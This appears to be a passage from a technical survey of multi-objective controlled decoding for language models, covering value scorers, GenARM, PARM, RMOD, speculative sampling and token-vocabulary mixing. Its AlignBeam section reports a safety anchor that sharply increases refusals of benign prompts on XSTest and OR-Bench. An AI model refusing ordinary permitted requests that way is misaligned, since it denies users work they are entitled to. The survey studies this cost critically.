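In the second, CD-Q, the target for a prefix is the average of the scorer's own estimates one token later, weighted by the frozen model's probabilities. If only two tokens can follow, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the scorer rates the results 0.2 and 0.9, the target is 0.41. Only a finished response gets its real grade as a target, but as training continues, these grades affect the targets for earlier and earlier prefixes. CD-Q can learn from responses written by another model, though it needs the frozen model's probabilities during training.

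Both prefix scorers are less accurate than the reward model that supplies their grades. On test pairs from the Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness data, the reward model matched the human choice 71% of the time and the scorers about 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The test uses complete responses, so the scorers may be less accurate on unfinished ones.

### Single tokens or blocks

A decoder can apply a prefix scorer to each token, as in the rule above, or to each block of tokens. In block-wise decoding, the frozen model writes K alternative continuations of M tokens, the decoder keeps the one with the highest score, and the process repeats. If a block is as long as the response, this is ordinary best-of-K sampling. Shorter blocks let the user start reading once the decoder has chosen the first block, instead of waiting for K full responses.

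Choosing one of K blocks makes the output diverge from the frozen model by at most log K − (K − 1)/K nats, and these amounts add up over the blocks. With K = 6, the limit is 0.96 nats per block, or 2.9 for a response of three blocks. Choosing the best of 50 whole responses (best-of-50) also has a limit of 2.9 nats. In an experiment that rewarded long replies, Mudgal and colleagues found that choosing blocks with K = 6 gave about the same length and divergence as best-of-50.

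For length, token-wise steering beat DPO and PPO at equal divergence, and block-wise CD-Q did better still. For helpfulness and harmlessness, token-wise steering hardly improved on the trained baselines, while block-wise steering improved on them a lot but fell short of best-of-K. Small scorer errors may matter less in block-wise steering, where the scorer only ranks six or eight continuations that are already likely under the frozen model. These experiments used PaLM 2-XXS, a small model, both as the frozen model and as the starting point for the scorers.

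Mudgal and colleagues combined two rewards in one experiment. Steering towards helpful and harmless replies also made them longer, so the researchers added a length scorer with a negative weight. Replies returned to their normal length but won less often against the unsteered model, so some of the original gain depended on length. The experiment shows that a user can correct a side effect without retraining, but it covers only two objectives, one of which is easy to measure, and does not compare this method with mixing specialist models.

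The same scorers also steered larger PaLM 2 models not used in their training, and performed about as well as best-of-K. This is a practical advantage over specialists, which developers have to retrain when they replace the underlying model.

### Language models as reward models

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, avoid the separate step of training a value model. Their scorer is itself a language model, π_r, and the reward of a response is its log-probability under that model. This reward splits into a sum over tokens, so the scorer produces a score for every possible next token in a single run. They call it an autoregressive reward model (ARM) and train it directly on human comparisons, so that the preferred response of each pair gets the higher total. With several objectives, the decoder samples in proportion to

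π_ref(v | h) Π_i π_r,i(v | h)^(α_i/β)

where π_r,i is the ARM for objective i and α_i is its coefficient.

This form does not restrict which rewards an ARM can express for complete responses. For any reward R, the log-probability of y under the distribution proportional to exp(R(y)) differs from R(y) only by a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect the optimum.

But decoding token by token is less exact, even with a single reward. Suppose the frozen model opens with A or B equally often. After A, it writes an ending with reward 2 in 99% of cases and one with reward −2 in the rest. After B, both possible endings have reward 1. At β = 1, the optimum opens with A 73% of the time. An exact ARM gives A a weight of e² + e^(−2) = 7.5 and B a weight of 2e = 5.4, so the decoder opens with A only 58% of the time. This happens because the ARM sums over all endings without weighting them by the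 frozen model's probabilities. An exact specialist avoids this error because its training starts from those probabilities.

In practice, the approximation is competitive with training. Xu and colleagues used GenARM to steer a LLaMA-7B model on 300 prompts and had GPT-4 compare the responses with those of a DPO-trained model. GenARM won 48% of the comparisons and lost 45%. ARGS, which applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished text, won 24% against the same DPO model. GenARM took 7 seconds to generate 128 tokens, slightly less than ARGS, while a method that generates a continuation for each candidate token took 131 seconds.

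A small ARM can also steer a large model. A 7B ARM closed more than 70% of the gap between an untuned 70B Tülu 2 model and its DPO version. For two objectives, Xu and colleagues trained one ARM for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, then used GPT-4 to compare the steered Alpaca-7B model with the unsteered one. GenARM achieved a better frontier than parameter merging and a similar one to retraining the model for each weighting of the objectives.

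### Reward scales that do not match

The coefficients in that experiment look odd. Xu and colleagues vary the helpfulness coefficient from 0 to 1 and choose the harmlessness coefficient so that

α_helpful/β + 0.2 α_harmless/β = 1

The harmlessness coefficient is 2.5 when the helpfulness coefficient is 0.5, and 5 when the helpfulness coefficient is 0. It probably needs this extra factor of 5 because the harmlessness ARM's scores differed less between tokens, so the same coefficient had a smaller effect. Someone has to find such a factor by hand for every set of scorers.

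This example shows what happens without a correction. Suppose the frozen model gives three candidates equal probability, λ = 1, and the user gives both objectives a weight of 0.5. The last column shows the result if the same helpfulness scores were on a scale of 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1.

| Candidate | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Probability | Probability with helpfulness × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
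| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| C | 0 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The user's weights are still 0.5 and 0.5, but the output is the same as with weights of 0.91 and 0.09 on the original scores and a λ 5.5 times as large. So the change of units changed both the balance between the objectives and the distance from the frozen model. Adding 10 to every helpfulness score would not have changed the output, because a constant cancels in the softmax.

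Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) state in *Swiss-Knife* that when a decoder ranks a batch of candidates by a weighted sum of scores, each scorer's influence on the ranking is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its scores within the batch. They used DPO to train three small adapters, for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and measured typical standard deviations of 0.0035, 0.0008 and 0.0050 respectively. By their calculation, equal weights give helpfulness 39% of the influence, honesty 9% and harmlessness 52%.

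Their remedy is to subtract the batch average from each scorer's values and divide by the standard deviation before applying the weights. Scores of 0 to 1 and 0 to 10 then give the same result. At each step, a 3B model drafts seven candidate continuations, the three adapters score them, and pairwise comparisons decide a tournament whose results feed into a random choice of the winner. (The tournament also uses an estimate of each score's uncertainty. Swapping these estimates at random between candidates made almost no difference, so they seem to carry little information about individual candidates.)

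However, dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise. If all seven continuations of a cake recipe are equally harmless, the tiny differences between their harmlessness scores are noise, but normalising makes them as large as the differences in helpfulness. The harmlessness scorer then has as much influence on the recipe as on a batch where one continuation is dangerous. A fixed scale for each scorer, measured once over many prompts, would avoid this while still correcting for the scorers' different units.

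A model judge graded the responses for quality, safety and honesty, and the researchers combined the three grades into a harmonic mean. Switching off the normalisation lowered this mean from 0.74 to 0.52. Honesty fell most, quality fell somewhat less, and safety hardly changed, as expected from the measured shares. The test is confounded because it also removed the normalisation between the tournament result and the adapters' scores, so the tournament result outweighed those scores by a factor of about 500.

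Equalising the scorers' influence gave the user little control. Across seven weightings, the correlation between an objective's weight and its grade was 0.21, which is not statistically significant. With all the weight on honesty, the honesty grade was 0.649, lower than the 0.694 it reached under two mixed weightings.

Over the full set of prompts, Swiss-Knife had a harmonic mean of 0.797, compared with 0.750 for the frozen model, 0.708 for parameter merging and 0.474 for MOD, which refused 67% of the prompts. These results are weak evidence about mixing specialists. When one objective has all the weight, MOD and parameter merging both reduce to the same specialist and should produce similar text. But with all the weight on helpfulness, MOD scored 0.494 and merging 0.688, so the two baselines must have differed in some other way. The reason for Swiss-Knife's lead over the frozen model is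 also unclear, because a different model, the 3B drafter, writes the candidates, and none of the five baselines is the drafter on its own.

Swiss-Knife is expensive to run as well. It produced 2.1 tokens per second, against 8.1 for MOD and 24.5 for the frozen model.

### One reward model for every weighting

Another way to deal with mismatched scorers is to train a single scorer that takes the user's weights as input. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, arguing that GenARM must run one ARM for each objective and that ARMs trained separately on different objectives may conflict when a decoder combines them.

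PARM attaches a small adapter to one language model. An ordinary adapter changes a weight matrix θ_0 by a product BA of two thin matrices. PARM places a small square matrix between them:

θ = θ_0 + s B W A

where s is a fixed scale. Part of W is the same for all users, and a linear layer computes the rest from the objective weights. With the ranks that the researchers used, this layer outputs 16 numbers, so most of the adapter is shared. During training, each step draws random objective weights, computes the ARM loss for every objective, and adjusts the adapter to lower the weighted sum of the losses. *UniARM* (2026), a later method of the same kind, describes the difference from GenARM in these terms: GenARM combines the outputs of several reward models, while PARM combines preferences inside the parameters of one.

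Minimizing a weighted sum of losses does not give quite the same result as taking a weighted sum of rewards. Suppose human raters prefer response 1 to response 2 for helpfulness 99% of the time and are split evenly on harmlessness. The reward differences are the log-odds of these preferences, 4.6 and 0, so at equal weights the combined reward should differ by 2.3, which corresponds to a 91% preference for response 1. The model with the lowest combined loss instead learns the average of the two percentages, 74.5%, which corresponds to a reward difference of only 1.1. PARM therefore averages the preferences, as a linear opinion pool does, and this weakens strong preferences on a single objective.

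Lin and colleagues compared PARM with GenARM and with specialists in three settings. In the first, all the methods start from Alpaca-7B, and the baselines include MOD and parameter merging with ordinary 7B specialists. In the other two, the large model stays frozen, and MOD steers it with small specialists, as in proxy-tuning. Each cell gives the hypervolume, then the average weighted reward at the requested weights. The last column is for the third setting.

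| Method | Alpaca-7B, two objectives | Alpaca-65B steered by 7B, two objectives | Llama-2 7B steered by 1.1B, three objectives | Seconds per 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter merging | 69.8 / 1.40 | – | – | – |
| MOD | 90.0 / 2.15 | 96.6 / 2.94 | 42.9 / 0.92 | 59.0 |
| GenARM | 99.3 / 0.80 | 114.8 / 1.81 | 44.4 / 0.93 | 48.4 |
| PARM | 113.4 / 2.59 | 121.7 / 3.46 | 82.1 / 1.42 | 39.0 |

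In the first two settings, GenARM has a larger hypervolume than MOD but a much lower weighted reward. It can reach good compromises, but at the wrong weights, so MOD's specialists gave the user better control. Lin and colleagues attribute GenARM's mismatch to the separate training of the ARMs. Mismatched scales are at least as plausible a cause, since their version of GenARM's rule uses plain weights that sum to 1, with nothing like the factor of 0.2 that Xu and colleagues needed on the same dataset.

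The higher hypervolumes of GenARM and PARM may partly reflect sharper sampling. The exponents on the frozen model and the ARMs sum to 2, compared with 1 in MOD. The ARMs started as copies of the frozen model in the first setting, so if training had changed nothing, the decoder would square the frozen model's probabilities, which is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Lin and colleagues do not report how far each method moves from the frozen model, so we can't separate this effect from a better trade-off between the objectives.

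PARM needs 1.5 million trained parameters for three objectives, compared with 4.6 million for three ARMs or three small specialists. Lin and colleagues describe its decoding as k times faster than GenARM's for k objectives, but in the measurement with three objectives it took 20% less time, partly because every method still has to run the frozen model. PARM is also less modular, since adding a fourth objective means training the reward model again, whereas GenARM only needs one more ARM.

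### Weights that protect the worst objective

All the methods so far need weights from the user, who may not know what to ask for. The method in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, which appeared at ICLR 2026 and goes by the name RMOD, computes the weights during decoding so that no objective falls far behind. At each step it solves

max over π, min over w of λ Σ_i w_i V_i(π) − KL(π‖π_ref)

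where π is the distribution over the next piece of text and V_i(π) is the average value of objective i under it. This is a game between the decoder, which picks π, and an opponent, who picks the weights that make the result look worst. For a given π, the opponent puts all the weight on the objective with the lowest value, so the decoder is maximising its lowest value minus the penalty.

The objective is linear in the weights and concave in π, so the minimax theorem allows the two players to swap places. The opponent can then choose the weights first, and the decoder's best reply to fixed weights is the familiar tilted distribution π_ref exp(λ Σ_i w_i V_i), normalised. Substituting it leaves a problem in the weights alone:

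minimise over w: log E[exp(λ Σ_i w_i V_i)]

where the average is over text from the frozen model. This function is convex, so a simple descent method finds its minimum, and it has only as many variables as there are objectives. At the solution, every objective with a positive weight has the same average value, and the others have higher ones.

In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, π_ref is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), reward 1 is 0.69 for B, reward 2 is 1.39 for C, and all other rewards are 0. With λ = 1, equal weights give average rewards of 0.22 and 0.42. The worst-case weights, 0.805 and 0.195, give the distribution (0.389, 0.407, 0.204), under which both rewards average 0.28.

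The worst-case solution depends on the zero point of each reward as well as its scale. Adding 1 to reward 2 for every answer doesn't change the best model for any fixed weights, but it means reward 2 is never the worst objective. Reward 1 then gets all the weight, and the average of reward 2 in its original units falls to 0.21. A user who relies on worst-case weights therefore needs to know that a score of 0.5 for safety is as good as a score of 0.5 for helpfulness. Two reward models from different developers don't provide that information.

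In RMOD, the frozen model samples 16 candidate blocks at a time, and a value model for each objective scores them. A few update steps then adjust the objectives' weights, which start out equal, and the decoder keeps the block with the highest weighted score. The published update multiplies each sampled block's term by the block's probability, which is questionable because sampling already favours probable blocks. Because the probabilities of 16-token blocks can differ by many orders of magnitude, one or two blocks may largely determine the weights.

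The experiments used Gemma-2-2b-it and trained the value models with the CD-FUDGE method. On the Anthropic data, RMOD had a higher worst-case reward than block-wise decoding with fixed equal weights, and raising λ moved more weight onto harmlessness, the weaker objective. Other experiments used up to ten objectives from ValuePrism, a dataset of human values such as autonomy and compassion. RMOD had a higher worst-case reward than equal weights for every number of objectives tested, but the worst-case reward of both methods fell as the number of objectives grew.

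The advantage was smaller with GPT-4o as the judge. A response won if the lower of its helpfulness and harmlessness grades was higher than the lower of the two grades for the frozen model's response.

| Method | Worst-case win rate | KL divergence from the frozen model | Seconds per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 59.1% | at most 27.7 | 3.28 |
| Model fine-tuned on RMOD's responses | 57.9% | 8.5 | 0.32 |
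| Equal weights, block-wise | 57.6% | at most 28.1 | 3.14 |
| GRPO on the averaged reward | 54.6% | 336.1 | 0.32 |
| DPO on the averaged reward | 52.8% | 0.5 | 0.32 |

With about a thousand test prompts, a lead of 1.5 points over equal weights could easily be chance. Computing the weights adds 4.5% to the time, but block-wise decoding takes ten times as long as running one model. Fine-tuning a model on RMOD's responses avoids this slowdown and keeps most of the gain, but the weights are then fixed again.

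MOD and parameter merging, both using specialists trained by GRPO, had lower worst-case rewards than block-wise decoding with equal weights. The GRPO model in the table, which was trained on the averaged reward, diverged from the frozen model by more than 300 nats, while the DPO model hardly diverged at all. If the GRPO specialists diverged as much, MOD was combining badly overtrained models, and a comparison with specialists at a divergence of 10 or 20 nats would be more informative.

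### Rewards for tokens and for steps

A human comparison records which of two responses is better but not which words made it better, so an ARM has to divide this single judgement among all the tokens. In the LLMdoctor paper, Shen and colleagues argue that neutral words such as "and" then receive high scores only to make the token scores add up to the right total. They also argue that strong steering makes a large model imitate the small model steering it, so the small model's abilities limit the result.

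LLMdoctor derives token rewards from the frozen model. The model scores each response in a preference dataset under two prompts, one asking for helpful answers and the other for answers that leave out important information. The absolute difference between a token's two log-probabilities measures how much the token matters. Tokens below a threshold get a reward of zero. The others get a positive reward if people preferred the response and a negative reward if they didn't. A small guidance model then learns to make its probabilities agree with these rewards over every stretch of text in a response, from short passages to the whole.

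This procedure ignores which of the two prompts made the token more probable. An evasive phrase in an otherwise good answer may be much more probable under the unhelpful prompt, yet it receives a high positive reward because the difference is large and people preferred the answer. Using the signed difference would avoid this, but the reward would then rely on what the model associates with helpfulness instead of the human label.

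Process reward models score each step of a response, such as one line of a calculation, as a compromise between scoring tokens and scoring complete responses. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) present MAHALO, a framework that trains these models for several kinds of objective. Where a program can check the final answer, as in mathematics, they complete the solution several times from each step. The step's training target is its own correctness label plus the fraction of completions that end in the right answer, discounted for each remaining step. For example, with a discount of 0.9, a correct step two steps from the end has a target of 1 + 0.9² × 0.5 = 1.405 if half of its completions succeed.

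For a subjective objective, such as how engaging an explanation is, the researchers use a language model they calibrated against human ratings to judge the completions, and they count a step as good if most pass. Completing a tutoring conversation would need a real student, so the judge grades the conversation so far. For general questions without clear steps, the researchers instead apply an ordinary reward model to partial text, the practice that made ARGS inaccurate in GenARM's experiments.

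MAHALO can use these reward models to choose among candidate next steps while the language model writes. To reduce the compute that specialists need, it also offers one shared network with a separate output layer for each objective, each trained with DPO on its own data. The decoder takes a weighted average of the layers' logits. Since only the last layers differ, this is the same as merging the layers, so a blend needs no more compute than one ordinary model. However, the shared network learns from all the objectives at once, so the other objectives still influence the output when one layer gets all the weight.

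The researchers report that choosing steps with the reward model helped most when a program could check the answer, and that training on several objectives helped more when the rewards were subjective and noisy. This is plausible because a scorer's errors directly affect the output when the decoder picks the highest-scoring step.

### Steering a model that already fits the weights

All these methods steer the same frozen model for every user. Xie and colleagues argue in *Merge and Guide* that this is a mistake, because some models respond to steering better than others, and a model that suits a user who wants humour may not suit one who wants caution. Their method first uses Bone Soup, their earlier merging technique, to build a model suited to the user's weighting of the objectives. It then merges the objectives' value models into one and uses that to steer the language model. The decoder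 runs one language model and one merged value model, however many objectives there are.

The guide can be an explicit value model, which outputs a score, or an implicit one, which uses the log-ratio between a tuned model and its untuned version. Merging several guides works only if interpolating linearly between the parameters of two trained value models also gives good value models. Xie and colleagues tested this property, known as linear mode connectivity, and report that it holds for their value models.

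## Cost, speed and mismatched vocabularies

Multiplying the predictions of M specialists has no shortcut like merging value models, because the decoder needs every specialist's probabilities for every token.

### What M models cost

Each new token takes M forward passes, one through each model. Each model also needs memory for its parameters and for its key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at every step. The models can't share a cache because they compute different intermediate results from the same text. A 7-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes 14 GB. If it has 32 layers and caches two vectors of 4,096 numbers per layer for each token, as Llama-2 7B does, the cache grows by about 0.5 MB per token, or 0.5 GB for a text of 1,000 tokens.

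Running the models in parallel on separate processors helps less than one might expect, because the processors have to exchange predictions at every token. In *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) timed models whose probabilities they averaged, which takes the same number of model passes as multiplying them. Two small Qwen models generated 32.7 tokens per second when run in turn and 34.6 in parallel, compared with 63.7 for a single model. Three 7B models generated 17.4 in turn and 31.7 in parallel, compared with 54.7 for one. On RTX 3090 graphics cards, exchanging predictions made the parallel version slower than running the models in turn.

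### Three specialists on one base model

Storing the specialists as low-rank adapters, the pairs of thin matrices that PARM modifies, saves most of the memory that separate full models would need. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072, less than 1% as many. If the helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity specialists each adapt four such matrices in all 32 layers of the same 7B model, each specialist adds 16.8 million parameters, or 34 MB.

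| | Three separate 7B models | Three adapters on one 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 42 GB | 14.1 GB |
| Caches for 1,000 tokens | 1.6 GB | 1.6 GB |
| Forward passes per token | 3 | 3 |

The number of passes stays the same because the specialists' intermediate results differ from the first adapted layer onwards, so each later layer has to process them separately. If the adapters changed only the last 8 of the 32 layers, the specialists could share the first 24, and a token would take 24 + 3 × 8 = 48 layers of computation instead of 96. The reference model needs no extra parameter memory, since it is the base model with the adapters switched off. But a rule that includes it, such as one whose coefficients don't sum to 1, still needs a fourth pass and a fourth cache.

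The waiting time need not triple, however, because one processor can handle the three specialists as a batch and read their shared parameters from memory once. According to Fu and colleagues, reading memory takes up most of the time in generation, and arithmetic takes much less. The timings in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* fit this. Generating sixteen responses at once and keeping the best took 1.0 second per 100 tokens, about three times as long as generating one. A server that already fills its batches with other users' requests has no spare capacity, so three specialists use about three times as much processor time as one model.

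### Speculative sampling for formulas

Speculative sampling reduces the number of passes without changing the output distribution. In its original form, a small model proposes several tokens and a large model checks them all in one pass, which takes little longer than generating a single token. If the small model gives a proposed token probability m and the large model gives it p, the decoder accepts it with probability min(1, p/m). After a rejection, the decoder discards the later proposals and draws a replacement from the tokens for which p > m, with probability proportional to p − m.

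The garden-waste example shows why the result is exact. Here the helpfulness specialist proposes the token, and the target is an equal-weight mixture of the helpfulness and harmlessness specialists.

| Token | Proposal | Target | Proposed and accepted | Drawn as a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0 |
| Usually | 0.30 | 0.317 | 0.300 | 0.017 |
| Check | 0.18 | 0.388 | 0.180 | 0.208 |
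| Sorry | 0.02 | 0.091 | 0.020 | 0.071 |

The last two columns add up to the target. The check accepts 70% of proposals here. It accepts 87% when helpfulness has a weight of 0.8, because the mixture is then closer to the specialist that makes the proposals.

Dekoninck and colleagues extend the method to model arithmetic, where a formula may have several terms of the same size. The decoder computes one term for every token and postpones the others. Each postponed term has a speculative factor, the number of tokens the decoder writes before computing it. The decoder then computes the term for all those tokens in one pass and checks them against the formula with that term included. Dekoninck and colleagues prove that a series of these checks, each adding one term, produces a sample from the full formula. The decoder can postpone unions of models in the same way, but it has to compute classifier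 terms at every token.

They tested this with Llama-2-13b-Chat under different system prompts, and used a simple autocompletion table to predict some tokens before running any model. The results below are for formulas that add one or three prompted versions to the plain model.

| Formula | Calls per token, normal | Calls per token, speculative | Time per token, normal | Time per token, speculative |
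|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1.00 | 0.80 | 24.9 ms | 22.8 ms |
| M + 0.5 M_formal | 2.00 | 1.03 | 48.4 ms | 30.4 ms |
| M + 0.2 M_formal + 0.5 M_happy + 0.05 M_sports | 4.00 | 1.32 | 97.0 ms | 43.3 ms |
| M + M_formal + 0.1 M_angry + 0.4 M_sports | 4.00 | 1.44 | 97.0 ms | 46.1 ms |

The paper's headline reduction in model calls, up to 64%, matches the last row, although the row above it works out to 67%. Time falls by less, 52% to 55%. Dekoninck and colleagues describe the remaining overhead as marginal, but the four-term formulas still take 74% to 85% longer than the plain model.

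The saving shrinks as the added terms get more weight. For M + λM_a, calls per token rose as λ increased from 0.1 to 1 (equal weights), because the combined distribution moved further from that of the proposing model and the checks rejected more tokens. Specialists trained on conflicting rewards may also disagree more than one chat model does under two prompts, so the saving is probably smaller for them. The method does not reduce memory use, since every term keeps its own cache.

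### Models with different vocabularies

The product rule needs a shared vocabulary because models that tokenize text differently assign probabilities to different events. One vocabulary may contain "burn" as a single token while another splits it into "bur" and "n". The second model's probability for "bur" also covers "burden" and "burger", so multiplying it by the first model's probability for "burn" gives a meaningless number.

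Models with different token vocabularies still have bytes in common, the units in which computers store characters. Chan and colleagues therefore convert each model into one that predicts the next byte, by adding up the probabilities of all tokens that begin with that byte. Suppose model A gives "Yes" 0.5, "You" 0.2 and "No" 0.3, and model B gives "Ye" 0.3, "Y" 0.1 and "No" 0.6. The probability that the next byte is Y is 0.7 under model A and 0.4 under model B. The equal-weight geometric mixture gives Y 0.56 and N 0.44.

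After the Y, model B may have finished the token "Y" or be halfway through "Ye", and the decoder has to track both possibilities. The number of possibilities grows with the text, so Chan and colleagues keep at most 20 and drop the least likely.

Even when models share a vocabulary, mixing them byte by byte also gives a different result from mixing them token by token, because a logarithmic pool depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Sequential Monte Carlo reduces this difference because it targets the mixture over complete texts.

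Converting predictions from tokens to bytes is exact in principle but very slow. In a task that required writing JSON documents, Llama-3.1-8B took 0.33 seconds per request. Mixing its predictions under two prompts token by token took 1.93 seconds, and sequential Monte Carlo with ten particles took 4.62 seconds. With bytes instead of tokens, ten particles took 76 to 155 seconds, because each token becomes several steps and scoring each particle takes more model calls. These times partly reflect the set-up, since running the model twice per token would by itself only double the base model's time.

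### AlignBeam: translating tokens between vocabularies

Another approach, which takes less compute, translates one model's likely tokens into the other's vocabulary. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) use it in AlignBeam, which is meant to restore refusals in models that lost them during fine-tuning for medicine, finance or mathematics. The specialised model serves as the draft, and a small chat model, the anchor, is used to make its output more cautious. For each of the first few tokens, the decoder proceeds as follows.

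1. It takes the anchor's 50 most probable tokens, turns each into text and re-encodes the text with the draft's tokenizer.
2. If the result is a single draft token, that token's score is α times the anchor's probability plus 1 − α times the draft's. The default α is 0.5.
3. If the result is several tokens, the default version drops it. This happens to about 12% of the anchor's tokens when the models come from different families.
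4. It renormalises the scores.

The decoder takes the three highest-scoring first tokens and extends each one greedily into an opening of six mixed tokens. The draft model then finishes all three responses alone, and a 3B judge model picks the least harmful.

Chawla and colleagues call this logit mixing, but the formula in step 2 averages probabilities, so it is a linear pool, not a geometric mixture. Any token outside the anchor's translated top 50 is still excluded, because it gets a probability of zero. The translation would also work with a product of probabilities.

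They paired five drafts with one anchor, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each draft refused before and after pairing. AdvBench contains direct requests, and WildJailbreak contains longer attacks that disguise the request.

| Draft | Mixed tokens | AdvBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (general) | 6 | 17.5% → 94.4% | 13.3% → 19.7% |
| MedLlama-3-8B (medicine) | 6 | 40.2% → 91.7% | 14.1% → 16.2% |
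| Finance-Llama3-8B (finance) | 6 | 29.6% → 94.8% | 42.7% → 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct (mathematics) | 20 | 11.2% → 80.6% | 11.5% → 15.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (general, shares the anchor's vocabulary) | 6 | 91.9% → 95.8% | 16.1% → 20.9% |

Mixing only the opening relies on earlier evidence that safety training mostly affects a response's first few tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B and α = 0.85, mixing three tokens was enough to raise refusals on AdvBench to 92.7%. But the draft model generates the rest of the response without mixing, which may be why results on WildJailbreak hardly improve. With only six mixed tokens, the mathematics model would begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer, so Chawla and colleagues raised its limit to 20 tokens.

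These percentages count responses that contain a stock phrase such as "I cannot". The gains are smaller when a judge model rates the responses. It rated 52.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's original AdvBench responses harmless and 98.3% of the steered ones. The gains are smaller partly because an untuned model often writes incoherent text, which is harmless but isn't a refusal.

The anchor also makes the model refuse more harmless prompts. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from 5.6% to 40.0% on XSTest, which checks for exaggerated caution, and from 11.0% to 22.3% on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of benign prompts that look risky. The "hard prefix" baseline, which forces a fixed opening onto every response, did about as well as AlignBeam without a second model. It refused 97.7% of prompts on AdvBench and 23.7% on OR-Bench-Hard. The case for running an anchor is therefore weak when the goal is plain refusals.

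The drop in accuracy looks small, from 77.0% to 76.6% on school mathematics and from 13.1% to 12.7% on medical questions. The medical result is weak evidence, because the original score is already below random guessing on a multiple-choice test. Both results also come from a milder setting, with one candidate, no judge and a more permissive prompt for the anchor, so they don't show how much accuracy falls in the safety setting.

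That setting takes 4.9 to 6.6 times as long as the draft model alone, mostly because the draft model writes three full responses. With one candidate and three mixed tokens, AlignBeam takes about twice as long as the draft model and keeps about 80% of the safety gain.

### Running one model per token

For a linear pool, most of the forward passes are unnecessary. Fu and colleagues pick one model at random for each token, with probabilities equal to the weights, and sample from it. Each token's probability is then Σ_i w_i π_i(token), exactly the weighted average. A model that has missed some tokens processes them in a single pass when it is next picked. This was 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast as running all the models in turn, and three 7B models together reached 46 tokens per second. The method requires sampling, because greedy decoding has to find the token with the highest average probability.

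In a geometric mixture, one model can make a token very unlikely by giving it a probability near zero, but this method doesn't allow that. If the helpfulness specialist gives a dangerous token a probability of 0.5 and the harmlessness specialist gives it 0.0001, the method with equal weights emits the token about a quarter of the time.

Fu and colleagues sketch an extension to other rules. If the combined probability of every token is at least λ times its probability under one model, the decoder can sample from that model alone in a share λ of the steps. In the garden-waste example, the equal-weight geometric mixture meets this condition for the helpfulness specialist with λ = 0.41, the ratio of 0.204 to 0.50 for "Yes". But the decoder has to know λ before it runs the other model, and a geometric mixture has no useful lower limit, because the ratio approaches zero when the other model gives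 a token a probability near zero. Speculative sampling avoids this problem by running the other model later and correcting the tokens.

### Training one model to imitate the mixture

Distillation moves the extra computation from decoding to training. The mixture generates responses to a set of prompts, and a single model learns to reproduce them. The best published evidence comes from *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, which fine-tuned a model on RMOD's responses. RMOD used one frozen model with value models, so the result doesn't show how well a single network can imitate a product of specialists.

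Distillation saves time overall only if users request enough responses at the same weights. Suppose responses have 200 tokens, the developer needs 10,000 of them for training, and fine-tuning takes five hours. If each model takes 0.32 seconds per 100 tokens, running three specialists in turn takes 1.92 seconds per response, and a distilled model takes 0.64. Generating the training set with the specialists takes 5.3 hours, so distillation takes 10.3 hours in total, which the faster model recovers after about 29,000 responses. If the distilled model instead replaces the steered decoder, which takes 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, it recovers the time after about 14,000.

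Each weighting needs its own distilled model. Covering all 66 weightings of three objectives would take about 680 hours on these assumptions, no faster than retraining on each weighted reward. Distillation therefore suits a few popular weightings, and developers who have the specialists but not their reward functions. It also reduces the computation needed to correct token-by-token mixing, since the developer generates the extra candidate responses only once, while writing the training set.
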